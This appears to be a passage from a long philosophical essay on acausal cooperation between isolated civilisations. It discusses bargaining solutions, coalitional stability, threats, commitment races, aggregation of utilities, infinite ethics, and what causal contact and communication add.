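In the lopsided example, B gives everything and A gives 5/12 of its effort. A gets 1.083 and B gets 1.25. The weighted sum that fits this outcome counts A's utility three times as much as B's. But with those weights, every division of A's effort scores the same, so A couldn't work out from the weights alone that it should give 5/12. Oesterheld describes a similar problem in which three players divide two flavours of cake. If their utilities are linear, maximizing any weighted sum gives each flavour to the player with the highest weighted value for it. At least one player then gets nothing, unless there is a tie, which the weights can't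 break.

The solution also specifies a division for Alice and Bob, whose resources were unequal. Each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's good instead of 2, so Alice gets 11.3 instead of 11 and Bob gets 3.85 instead of 4.

The Nash bargaining solution is the only one that meets four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto optimal, it mustn't depend on the units of utility or on the players' names, and removing options that the players wouldn't have chosen anyway mustn't change it. Treutlein finds another version of the last condition especially appealing, which requires that if some players' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate, they arrive at the same result as before. In models of real haggling where players take turns making offers and face a small risk that talks will break down, the outcome also approaches the Nash solution as that risk goes to zero.

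The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could have gained. In the lopsided example, A would give 4/9 instead of 5/12, so A would get 1.056 and B 1.333. The two solutions also treat shared values differently. Suppose two of three players have the same goals, and the group has a surplus of 1 to divide between those goals and the third player's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each set of goals, while the Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goals. Treutlein prefers the Nash result, but someone who thinks a compromise should weigh value systems equally, however many agents hold them, might prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky result.

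When agents are uncertain about one another, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's version of the Nash bargaining solution weights each type of agent by its prior probability, so splitting one type into two identical ones doesn't change the result. But civilisations can apply this version consistently only if they have similar estimates of how common each type is.

### What happens without a deal

On Earth, the disagreement point is usually what happens if the parties walk away. Isolated civilisations never negotiate, so it is less clear what "no deal" means for them. The natural choice of disagreement point is the Nash equilibrium, in which each civilisation pursues its own values.

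Nash proposed another, the *threat point*. Each player chooses what it would do without a deal, to improve its share of the deal. In the original game this changes nothing, because the worst A can do to B is make sculptures, which A would do anyway. The threat point matters when one player can hurt the other while losing little itself.

In one of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if both act selfishly. The second can instead choose an action that leaves the first with −3 and itself with 2. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75, so the first gets less than if both had acted selfishly. Requiring the outcome to be a dependency equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it is one.

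Treutlein doubts that threats should count in ECL, because nobody issues any and carrying one out would mean committing to an action the threatener would rather not take. A rational agent might also refuse to treat coercion as a baseline. But bargaining theory is used in ECL only to predict what similar agents will think of, and if they think of bargaining, they may also think of threats.

### When a subgroup does better alone

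With more than two parties, some may prefer to leave the others out. An outcome is *coalitionally stable* if no subgroup could guarantee each of its members more by cooperating only among themselves. The *core* is the set of coalitionally stable outcomes.

The Nash solution can fall outside it. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players each get 3 on their own. Players 1 and 2 can help each other very efficiently and can also do a lot for player 3, who can do little for them. Under the Nash solution, player 3 gets 5.67 and the other two get 4.33 each, so the player who contributes least gains the most. But players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. That outcome, in which player 3 gets 3, is stable.

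In a second example, a partnership between two players hurts the third:

| Plan | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works for themselves | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Players 1 and 2 help only each other | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Players 1 and 2 help all three | 6 | 6 | 17 |

The third plan is better for everyone than the first. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each without player 3, while player 3 may insist on at least 15, which is what it gets when everyone works for themselves. No feasible plan satisfies all three players, so the core is empty.

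This conclusion depends on what happens to a player who is left out. Player 3 can expect 15 only if players 1 and 2 go back to working for themselves, and they have no reason to do that. Treutlein proves that at least one stable outcome always exists when utilities are separable and outsiders may form their own compromises but not make threats. In the second example, the stable outcome is the plan that gives 8, 8 and 5. This is a strong argument against measuring gains from the selfish default, since that baseline gives player 3 a claim here that the others can profitably ignore.

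Treutlein therefore suggests setting each player's disagreement point at the most that player could get alone if everyone else compromised in whatever way was worst for that player. This lowers player 3's claim from 15 to 5, but it doesn't guarantee stability. In the first example, each player's disagreement point is still 3, so the Nash solution doesn't change, and players 1 and 2 would still rather leave.

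Isolated agents leave a trade by adopting a narrower rule about whom to help. Oesterheld objects that similar agents will probably adopt such a rule too, but this objection is weaker for agents who already know that they contribute a lot. An agent should prefer to include everyone if it doesn't know which of the three positions in the first example it will occupy and cares equally about each. The average payoff is 4.78 if everyone is included, compared with 4.33 if players 1 and 2 exclude player 3.

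### Deals made before knowing who one is

Agents could try to reach better terms by choosing as though they didn't yet know their own circumstances. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two people will each control a distant machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. The first values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second values vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each can send 1 unit of cake to themselves or 1.2 units to the other person.

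Suppose the flavours are equally likely. If both keep their cake, each expects 1.5. If both always send it to each other, each expects 1.8. If all the cake goes to whoever likes the flavour more, each expects 2.2, so both should agree to this plan in advance. Then they learn that the machine makes vanilla. The plan now gives the first person nothing, while keeping the cake would give him 1.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should stick to the plan for the same reason it should pay in counterfactual mugging. Oesterheld agrees, and thinks people should commit to such plans before learning anything that would tempt them to change the weights. He also doubts the weights for a compromise across the universe would shift much in practice, because no civilisation can learn enough about distant regions to know it has been unlucky.

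In a *pre-existence deal*, the parties choose as though they didn't know what they would value, or even whether they would exist. They then all maximise the same utility function, which combines the utilities of all possible agents, weighted by how likely each agent was to exist.

Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade* (2017) compares such deals to insurance against non-existence that is sold too late. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) has a selfish reason to adopt a better theory before it meets a predictor, because doing so will win it more money. It has no such reason to pay in counterfactual mugging if it first hears of the game after the coin has landed against it. An agent can usually avoid this problem by changing its decision theory early, but it can't do so before it exists.

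Armstrong imagines a predictor who tells you that you had a 50% chance of being born with radically different values, which you now find stupid. Beforehand, a deal with that other person might have benefited you both. But honouring it would be a loss at every moment of your actual life, so an agent who declined would never have a reason to change its mind.

He allows that honouring the deal could benefit you in some cases: if you might be a simulation run before the real agent exists, if a large network of agents enforced the deal, or if every possible world is real and you care what happens in the others. In the last case, the other person does exist somewhere, and the deal is ordinary acausal trade.

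A committed updateless reasoner can reply that Armstrong assumes his conclusion by requiring the deal to benefit someone who already knows who they are. Even if that is right, the deal wouldn't settle the terms. Someone who doesn't yet know what they will value still needs a common scale for everyone's utilities, which is the problem the deal was meant to solve. The parties would also need the same estimates of which agents might have existed.

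Armstrong's objection is much weaker against Oesterheld's plan, because both people already exist and want cake when they make the plan. A civilisation that doesn't yet know how common its values are, or how useful its region is to others, is in a similar position and can still commit to terms from which it expects to gain.

### Would strangers choose the same rule?

A Schelling point is an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be one. It is simple, it follows from plausible conditions, and economists found it before its rivals. Google Scholar searches also returned more than ten times as many papers about it as about the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Treutlein concedes that this may partly reflect Nash's fame and head start, which would not carry over to other civilisations. The mathematical reasons could, though civilisations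 that never developed a similar theory of utility might not look for them.

A can't first work out what B will do and then choose its own terms, because B's choice depends on what B expects of A. If each can predict the other, A might try to commit to favourable terms and rely on B to predict this and adapt, but B could do the same. Treutlein describes the inference "if I look for plausible axioms and find them, the other agent will too" as a judgement about psychology, unsupported by any formal result. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, said that such difficulties were among his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

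The terms don't have to match exactly for both sides to gain. In the symmetric case with square-root returns, two civilisations that each give 20% instead of 50% get more than four fifths of the possible gain. If A gives 50% and B only 20%, A gets 1.15 and B gets 1.60, so both do better than the 1 they would get alone. Small changes in the estimates behind the Nash solution also change it only slightly. Mismatches do more harm with linear values. In the original game, if A gives everything and B gives only a quarter, A gets 0.75, which is less than it would get by staying out.

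Rough agreement on terms seems plausible between civilisations that reason alike, are in similar circumstances and have diminishing returns, because an equal split is the obvious answer for them and a near miss does little harm. If one side has far more to offer, they need a bargaining formula, and to use it they must first agree on what counts as no deal, whom to include and how common each set of values is. Human theorists haven't settled these questions even though they can read one another's papers, so there is little reason to expect civilisations that can't communicate to settle them the same way.

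## Whether gains to the traders raise collective value

Suppose A and B settle on terms and each ends up with 3 instead of 1. Both do better by their own values, but a third civilisation might dislike coral reefs, or might have liked the sculptures that A gave up. Whether the trade raises collective value depends on whose values count and how much.

The easiest standard of collective value to meet is a Pareto improvement among the traders, in which at least one gains and none loses. A weighted sum of utilities also includes everyone else the trade affects. Under an impartial moral view, the standard is whether the outcome is good, which may differ from whether anyone wants it.

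Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, discusses similar trades on Earth. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants less animal suffering, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor but eats meat. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor, and each thinks the world is better for it. Ord points out that such a deal guarantees an improvement only by the traders' own moral views. Outsiders may think it makes things worse, and they may be right. He doubts that such harm would outweigh the benefits if people of all views traded, because many trades would also please outsiders. If there is a correct moral view, he expects people's views to cluster near it.

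### Losses to outsiders

Treutlein's three-player example from the previous section's discussion of coalitions also shows how a trade can benefit the traders but lower the total value. Players 1 and 2 first pursue separate goals that player 3 also values. They then switch to a goal that only the two of them share.

| Plan | Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 | Sum | Sum if player 3 counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
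| Everyone works for themselves | 5 each | 15 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Players 1 and 2 help only each other | 8 each | 5 | 21 | 18.5 |
| Players 1 and 2 help all three | 6 each | 17 | 29 | 20.5 |

Players 1 and 2 each gain 3 from their deal and player 3 loses 10, so the unweighted sum falls by 4. If player 3 counted half as much as the others, the sum would rise by 1. With the others' weights at 1, the deal raises the weighted sum only if player 3's weight is below 0.6. Helping all three is better than the deal unless that weight is below a third.

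On Earth, player 3 could complain, or pay the others to stop. A civilisation beyond the horizon can do neither, so it depends on the traders to take its values into account. Under ECL, traders take only other cooperators' values into account. Agents who follow causal decision theory, and animals that can't reason about acausal trade, count only if some cooperator cares about them. So the sum that cooperators maximise can rise while the sum over everyone falls.

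Even if collective value is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, terrible trades could raise it. Oesterheld's sadists gain by cooperating, and with enough sadists and few enough victims, their gains could outweigh the victims' losses. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether trade between moral views would lead to a very good future, distinguishes between how much most views gain from trade and how good the resulting world is according to the correct view. It holds that the second is what ultimately matters. But someone who doesn't know which view is correct also has reason to care about the first.

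### Adding up different agents' utilities

The weights in the table determine whether the deal between players 1 and 2 is an improvement, so they need some justification. Fitting a bargain doesn't justify them, because each Pareto-optimal plan, however one-sided, fits some set of weights. In the previous section's lopsided bargain, A counted three times as much as B only because A could make three reefs with the effort of one sculpture.

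Ord also sees a difficulty in adding up the gains from moral trade. Gains from ordinary trade are mostly improvements in somebody's well-being, which economists have ways of adding up, but gains from moral trade are improvements by the standards of very different moral theories. If trade made the world 10% better by every theory's standards, that would be an answer of sorts. But if the improvement were 5% under one theory and 50% under another, there would be no clear way to average them, and under some theories such numbers can't be given at all.

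Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is the best-known argument for using a sum at all. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed, finite population and a finite set of outcomes. It concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome, and has three conditions:

1. The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
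2. So does the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each individual.
3. If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking is the ranking by expected total utility, provided that one chooses a suitable scale for each individual's utility.

People who value equality may reject the third condition. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two people both get 1 or both get 0. In another lottery, the toss decides which of them gets 1 and which gets 0. Each person has a 50% chance of getting 1 either way, so the condition implies that the lotteries are equally good. An egalitarian would prefer the first, which never leaves one person better off than the other. Greaves also mentions the objection that people's factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference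 as their tastes. That matters here because A and B might both favour a trade only because one of them is wrong about what the other wants.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi's utilities, which come from choices between gambles, may not measure well-being. If A is indifferent between two sculptures for certain and an even chance of none or five, the theory places the utility of two sculptures halfway between those of none and five. But perhaps A thinks two sculptures are less than half as good as five, and merely dislikes risk. In that case, the theorem supports adding up something other than how well off people are. Greaves considers this dispute trivial and semantic. She replies that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another, so Harsanyi had no precise measure of well-being to confuse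 with utility.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that he and Sen had overlooked a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but he did not accept that this feature rescues Harsanyi's conclusion. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further.

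Greaves's reply concerns the scale for a single individual. It doesn't provide a way to compare A's scale with B's, and the theorem holds whatever the exchange rate between the two scales.

Whether acausal trade raises the total also depends on whether we are summing preferences or well-being. If well-being means getting what one wants, A is better off when B makes sculptures. If it depends on experience, A gains nothing, and three reefs and three sculptures that nobody sees add nothing to total well-being. Trades that relieve suffering or create happy lives could still be valuable on that view, but their value would come from those lives and not from satisfying the traders' wishes.

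### Infinite worlds

In an infinite universe, the sum may be infinite or undefined. Bostrom says in *Infinite Ethics* that such a universe probably contains an infinite amount of good and an infinite amount of bad. In standard arithmetic, adding a finite amount to an infinite amount leaves the infinite amount unchanged, so it seems that nobody can make the world better or worse. This problem doesn't arise in a finite universe, however large, because, as Bostrom notes, an atrocity on Earth adds the same amount of suffering however many atrocities happen on other planets.

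Comparing worlds place by place avoids the need for totals, but two attractive principles then conflict. Imagine an endless row of civilisations numbered …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. In the first world, those numbered 1 and above trade and get 3 each, while the rest get 1 each. The second world is the same except that civilisation 0 also gets 3. It is better for civilisation 0 and worse for nobody, so it is better by the Pareto principle. But moving every payoff in the first world one place down the row produces the second world. Who gets which payoff doesn't matter under the principle of anonymity, so the two worlds are equally good by that principle.

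*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) keeps the Pareto principle and weakens anonymity, requiring only that the ranking of two worlds stays the same if we rearrange both in the same way. The second world can then be better. But a ranking can meet this requirement and still compare worlds only when nobody loses. Such a ranking doesn't determine whether the deal that hurts player 3 makes things better or worse overall.

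Others keep anonymity and weaken the Pareto principle. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) requires one world to rank above another only when no position is worse and all but finitely many are strictly better. A trade between A and B then needn't count as an improvement, nor does a trade that benefits every second civilisation forever. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) considers a slightly more demanding condition, which also counts improvements for a share of positions that approaches 100% further along the sequence. If infinitely many utility levels are possible, rankings that satisfy this condition exist, but nobody can construct one explicitly, so they are no use for making decisions.

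*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) replaces the single infinite total with hyperreals, which include many different infinite numbers. If ω is the value of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, then 3 + 3 + 3 + … is 3ω, and adding 2 to one term raises the total by exactly 2. A universe in which everyone trades is therefore three times as good as one in which nobody does, and even one trade between A and B raises the total.

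This precision has drawbacks. To add up value across space, Ord starts from a point and works outwards, but nothing in physics marks any point as the right place to start. Some totals depend on an arbitrary choice in how one constructs the numbers. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … may be infinitely positive or infinitely negative. Ord also acknowledges that his approach is "fanatical", because it ranks any chance of an infinitely valuable outcome, however small, above every finite outcome.

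These problems matter less for a trade between two civilisations. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that, under many ways of extending ethics to infinite worlds, someone who can affect only a finite part of the world may reason as though the rest didn't exist. They regard cases with infinite effects as unresolved. ECL may be such a case, since *On infinite ethics* lists acausal influence as one way we might affect infinitely many places.

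The comparison is still easy if cooperation raises payoffs from 1 to 3 at about the same rate everywhere. Every large enough region then contains more value with cooperation than without it, wherever one starts. If gains and losses occurred in alternating, ever-larger shells, like the terms of Ord's alternating sum, the option with more value could change each time the region expanded.

### Mistakes and unwelcome goods

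Traders who are wrong about each other's values may both end up worse off. Suppose A gives up one sculpture to grow three reefs, and B wants reefs with probability r. If B would otherwise be indifferent to them, A's help does more good than harm on average when 3r > 1, or r > 1/3. If B would otherwise dislike reefs as much as it might have liked them, r must exceed 2/3. On Earth, a disappointed customer would soon complain, but A and B can't communicate, so they could go on making things the other doesn't want for billions of years.

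Under ECL, such errors may not average out, because distant agents who reason as A does probably make the same mistakes about one another. The similarity that gives A a reason to cooperate also makes it likely that many regions will end up with the same unwanted goods. Nguyen and Aldred tentatively expect agents to be fairly good at working out how to benefit others, but nobody can check whether they are.

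Agents who understand one another perfectly may cooperate on something that others think is bad. Forethought gives two examples in its note on moral public goods, which are goods that many people value for moral reasons. People might together fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which Forethought considers harmful, or set aside vast stretches of space as nature preserves, which it considers worthless. Without cooperating, they would have spent the resources on themselves, which would have done at least a little good. Forethought doesn't expect such losses to be the main effect of cooperation, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

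Cooperation makes the choice of shared goals more important. If people who care only slightly about a goal end up spending everything on it, whether the goal is worth pursuing matters more than how much they care. Forethought mentions sadism and nothingness as shared goals that would be bad or valueless.

### Threats

A threat is a commitment to do something that another party hates unless that party makes a concession. Isolated civilisations can't attack each other, but each could fill its own region with things the other hates. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources for uses he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. A trade, by contrast, leaves both sides better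 off by their own values.

Even rare threats could do great damage if agents carried them out. Suppose cooperation raises the value of each unit of resources from 1 to 3. If a fraction f of resources goes into carrying out threats, and each unit used this way does h units of harm, the average value per unit is 3(1 − f) − hf. With h = 3, carrying out threats must use a third of all resources to cancel the gains from cooperation. With h = 100, just under 2% is enough. Forethought gives several reasons why h might be large. One is that some terrible things may take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. Threats can also lower value even if agents never carry them out, because people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to those who are willing.

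Cooperation could make threats easier, because someone can threaten a whole group with one thing that all its members hate. Forethought expects the members to still be better off overall by their own values. It is less confident about agents who mainly want to prevent bad outcomes, since they face the threats but get less of the benefit.

The usual argument is that sound agents would ignore threats, because nobody gains by threatening an agent that will predictably refuse. A policy of refusing is therefore better than deciding case by case. Isolation provides some further protection, because B can respond to A's threat only if it can predict that threat, and a general theory of civilisations is unlikely to be detailed enough for this. A's offers of trade fail for the same reason.

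However, threats can be hard to identify. Treutlein notes that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on what one takes as the default. For example, A might say it will stop growing reefs unless B makes more sculptures. This is a threat if B was entitled to the reefs and an ordinary offer if B wasn't. An agent that refuses all threats must first decide what it is entitled to, and others may disagree.

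One proposal is to reject unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If the proposer demands $7, the other player accepts 70% of the time. The proposer then gets $4.90 on average, less than the $5 from an equal division. But if the proposer makes the demand anyway, the full $10 is lost 30% of the time.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) doubts that this solves the problem. The approach works if almost everyone adopts the same policy, or if the other side adapts to yours. But you have made your policy independent of the other side's so that they can't exploit you, and they may have done the same. Capable agents also needn't converge on one way of bargaining, because the best way depends on whom they expect to bargain with. The post still predicts that smart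 agents will avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, since extreme demands are riskier than fair ones.

### Races to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that agents who choose only by consequences have a similar incentive to commit before they have thought carefully. An agent that commits first can bully any agent that learns of the commitment before making its own. An agent counts as first if the other takes its commitment into account when deciding, regardless of the order in time, so isolated civilisations could race in this sense too.

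The post describes two hypothetical artificial agents that commit early to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and when they meet, they go to war. In the lopsided bargain between A and B, the two solutions require A to give 5/12 and 4/9 of its effort, a difference of only 1/36. If A refused to give more than 5/12 and B refused to accept less than 4/9, they would not trade. A would miss out on a gain of at least 5%, and B on at least 25%. If they had also promised to punish each other, the outcome could be worse than if neither had thought about trading.

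Updateless agents avoid some hasty commitments, because they can later do whatever a wiser version of themselves would have committed to. But they also have reason to ignore information that would weaken their position, including the other side's demands. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions*, two such agents are still in a game of Chicken, and each will be tempted to drive straight if it expects the other to swerve.

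The post also discusses a proposal by Yudkowsky for limiting the damage. When two sides disagree about what is fair, each offers a series of outcomes that get worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, such as 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. They eventually meet at a deal that wastes some value but is better than fighting, and neither can gain by starting with a greedier demand. But a side that expects the other to back down may refuse to take part, because it would lose the advantage it gets from the other's fear of fighting.

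*The Commitment Races problem* argues that the stakes justify much more thought, though it doesn't claim that disaster is likely. For civilisations beyond each other's horizons, the danger depends on how well they can predict one another. If they can't predict each other's specific commitments, they have little reason to race.

### Whether to abstain

Someone who accepts these worries might conclude that acausal cooperation is bad by her values and decide not to take part, hoping that similar agents will also stay out. Nguyen and Aldred reply that this probably wouldn't work. Her rule is to cooperate only if more cooperation in the world would be good by her values. Similar agents with other values will apply the same rule and reach a different answer. If their values are exactly opposed to hers, they will judge more cooperation to be good, so they will cooperate. She then suffers the effects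 of their cooperation without getting the benefits of her own.

For example, suppose that her opponents' cooperation lowers her payoff by 10. Joining in lowers it by another 1, but is evidence that other agents will do things worth 4 to her. She gets −7 if she cooperates and −10 if she abstains. She would have preferred a world without any cooperation, where she would get 0, but that isn't one of her options.

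The reply therefore shows that abstaining may be pointless, but not that cooperation is good for everyone. It also assumes that some cooperator can advance her values. If none could, she would lose 1 by joining and gain nothing, like the first person in Oesterheld's line.

Her reason for abstaining also matters. If she rejected ECL because she thought the theory was wrong, that would be some evidence that her opponents reject it too. But she can't decide it is wrong just because that suits her, since opponents who followed the same policy would decide it is right, which suits them.

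Nguyen and Aldred conclude that an agent should ask whether more cooperation is good given all the values that agents across the universe probably hold, not just her own. They would be surprised if it weren't, but in that case staying out would itself be the cooperative choice, because it would benefit agents as a whole. Their expectation is reasonable if cooperators understand one another and avoid threats. But agents who never cooperate also have values, and player 3's losses show that what benefits cooperators may harm these agents.

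### Whether widely shared goods are the best ones

If there is no moral truth beyond what people value on reflection, a good that almost everyone values should be good by most people's standards, though someone with unusual values has less reason to be confident that it is good by theirs. If there is a moral truth, Forethought sees some reason for optimism, because many people may care at least a little about using resources in the way that is impartially best. Cooperation could direct many resources to that use even if each person's concern is weak. *Convergence and Compromise* also points out that if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it with little sacrifice, the few who do care could offer them something in exchange for doing so.

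But cooperation may favour goods that appeal strongly to a large group, as with the nationalist, over goods with universal appeal. Even universal appeal within a group can be misleading. Humans might all agree to create societies of happy humans, even though other kinds of minds could get more joy or freedom from the same resources. Forethought thinks this is less of a concern for acausal cooperation, because the partners could include aliens with very different bodies and histories. Something that appeals to all of them is less likely to reflect the biases of one species.

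But the partners may be less diverse than this suggests, since they are all civilisations that survived long enough to consider ECL. Forethought notes that they might all want survival, growth and knowledge because these are useful for almost any goal, even if they aren't valuable in themselves. And if knowledge is valuable in itself, people who want it only because it is useful will probably produce too little of it. As an analogy, *Convergence and Compromise* notes that someone who wants to own as many books as possible will end up with far more of them than someone who reads to be well informed.

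## What causal contact adds and what it costs

If civilisations A and B could already cooperate in isolation, contact that lets them trade in the ordinary way may add less than one would expect. It also exposes them to dangers that isolation rules out.

### What isolated agents can already do

In the original game, A grows three reefs, B makes three sculptures, and each gets a payoff of 3. Each works at home with its own materials, and neither needs to travel or communicate, so the plan is as feasible for isolated civilisations as for neighbours. The same is true of any plan, for any number of regions, in which each region does its own part. If utilities are additively separable across regions, such a plan is also worth as much to isolated agents as to neighbours.

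Contact can therefore help in only two ways. It can make new plans possible, such as moving goods, pooling resources or sharing knowledge. It can also make agents more likely to carry out a plan that was already possible, because they can communicate, check on each other, enforce agreements and deal with each other repeatedly.

This argument is an inference from Treutlein's model of ECL, not a result he states. In the model, every possible compromise consists of actions that each agent can take in its own universe, so the agents already have the means to carry out an agreement.

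Some new plans could be very valuable. If a kind of glass needs B's sand and a mineral found only near A, neither civilisation can make it alone. A project may also be too large for one region's resources. And if A has discovered how to double a reef's yield, B could use the method as soon as A described it, whereas an isolated B might never think of it.

Isolated agents can carry out a plan only if each can also work out its own part without hearing from the other. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) describes a plan in which two players send each other their private numbers, and each then plays the product of the two. Each player acts alone, but neither could work out what to do without the other's message. Similarly, B may be able to make clear or coloured glass without knowing which A prefers. If B guesses wrong half the time and A has no use for the wrong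 kind, A gets 1.5 sculptures' worth of help on average. One honest message from A would raise that to 3.

### What talking adds

Talking alone doesn't get A and B out of a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call messages that are free to send and bind nobody *cheap talk*. *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (2013) cites a result that, in the setting it studies, rational players can use cheap talk to reach only averages of the payoffs from Nash equilibria. The original game has just one Nash equilibrium, in which each civilisation works for itself, so A and B could exchange any number of promises and still get 1 each.

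Communication before the game doesn't help in the version with square-root returns either. *Extreme Equilibria* (2026), which uses correlated equilibrium to represent such communication, notes that if each agent's utility is concave in its own action (roughly, if returns diminish), there is only one correlated equilibrium and communication can't improve on it. This result applies here because A's utility is concave in the share of resources it gives away.

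Talk is more useful when the players mainly need to avoid a clash. *Quantized Poker* (2009) gives a version of Chicken in which each driver gets 2 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 3. Drivers who choose independently at random average 1 each. If a referee instead picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, with equal probability, and privately tells each driver what to do, each averages 5/3 and neither can gain by disobeying. A referee can't help like this when each player has a strongly dominant strategy, because the players will ignore advice to do anything else.

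Two civilisations might not even need a referee to make such coordinated choices. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) proposes a way for players to do this by exchanging encrypted messages. It also cites 2003 work by Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart, who found that when one of two players has private information, a long conversation can lead to better outcomes than a single exchange.

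These results assume that each player treats the others' choices as fixed when it considers changing its own. Agents who follow EDT could gain more from talking. They might learn how similarly they reason, as Alice and Bob did with their test, or agree on the terms of a trade they both already wanted.

But contact can also destroy the evidence that gave the civilisations a reason to cooperate, as the postal worker's predictions did. If each could see what the other had done, but neither could reward or punish the other, they might cooperate less than they would in isolation.

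### Enforcement and repeated dealing

Contracts and repetition replace the missing evidence with ordinary incentives to help. In the original game, each civilisation gains 1 by defecting. A court could make helping the dominant choice by fining defectors more than 1, but it would need power over both civilisations.

Repeated dealing needs no court. Suppose A and B help each other year after year, and each will stop for good if it sees the other defect. A gets 3 a year while both cooperate. If it defects, it gets 4 a year until B notices, and 1 a year from then on. Let x be the value A now places on a unit of utility that arrives when B responds. Continuing to cooperate is at least as good if

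3 ≥ 4(1 − x) + x, or x ≥ 1/3.

If A discounts the future by 1% a year, perhaps because the arrangement has a 1% chance of ending each year anyway, B must notice what A does within about 109 years. If they are six million light years apart, B can't notice for six million years, so A's discount rate would have to be below about one part in 5.5 million a year. Distance can therefore weaken the usual supports of trade long before two civilisations are out of each other's reach.

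### Local and distant values

How much contact adds also depends on what the agents care about. Civilisations that care only about what happens on their own planets can't gain from acausal trade, so all their gains from trade depend on contact. If they also value distant outcomes, acausal trade may already have given them most of those gains.

Suppose contact comes with a reliable contract, but a third of any cargo is lost on the way. Agents with local values each ship three units and receive two, while agents with distant values can leave the goods where they are.

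| Agents | Payoff in isolation | Payoff with contact | Added by contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local values | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Distant values, no correlation | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Distant values, perfect correlation | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Here, the agents who gain most from contact are those who care about distant outcomes but have no reason to cooperate without a contract. Someone who doubts that correlation extends to agents with different values should therefore see contact as more valuable than a firm believer in ECL does. Most real agents would care about both local and distant outcomes, and contact would at least help them satisfy their local values.

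### Why being together can be worse

There is a simple argument that contact can never make two civilisations worse off as a group: if they have nothing to gain from each other, they can carry on as before. Game theorists call the underlying property *superadditivity*. Let v(S) be the largest total utility that a group S can secure for its members, on some common scale. Then v is superadditive if, for any two groups S and T with no members in common,

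v(S and T together) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

The groups can get at least as much together as the total they can get apart. In the original game, A and B can each secure 1 alone and can reach a total of 6 together.

However, superadditivity concerns what A and B could do as a united group, and they may not act as one. After contact, A can carry on as before only if B leaves it alone. If they fight and each ends up with 0.5, their total is 1, half of what they had in isolation. They could still have had 6, but only if both had agreed to it.

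It is hard to see why rational agents would let this happen. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, raises the same puzzle about states. In his example, two sides can agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100, so its expected value to each is $30. Both sides would therefore do better with any division that gives each more than $30.

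In general, if A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would reduce the two sides' utilities by c_A and c_B, both prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share between

p − c_A and p + c_B.

This *bargaining range* is as wide as the total loss from fighting. It exists as long as the sides don't enjoy gambling and can divide whatever is at stake finely enough. Fearon therefore rejects explanations that rest only on the absence of a world government or the benefits each side expects from winning. An explanation has to show why the sides don't find a bargain in the range, or don't keep to it.

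One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength. If both sides are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. Fearon shows that, in his model, announcements with no penalty for bluffing generally leave the risk of war unchanged. If some announcement made A demand less, B would make it even if B were weak, so A would learn nothing from it.

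Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own largely untested army. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about that army's quality, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A state can signal its strength more convincingly by mobilising troops, because a weak state would hesitate to do so, but mobilising can itself make war more likely.

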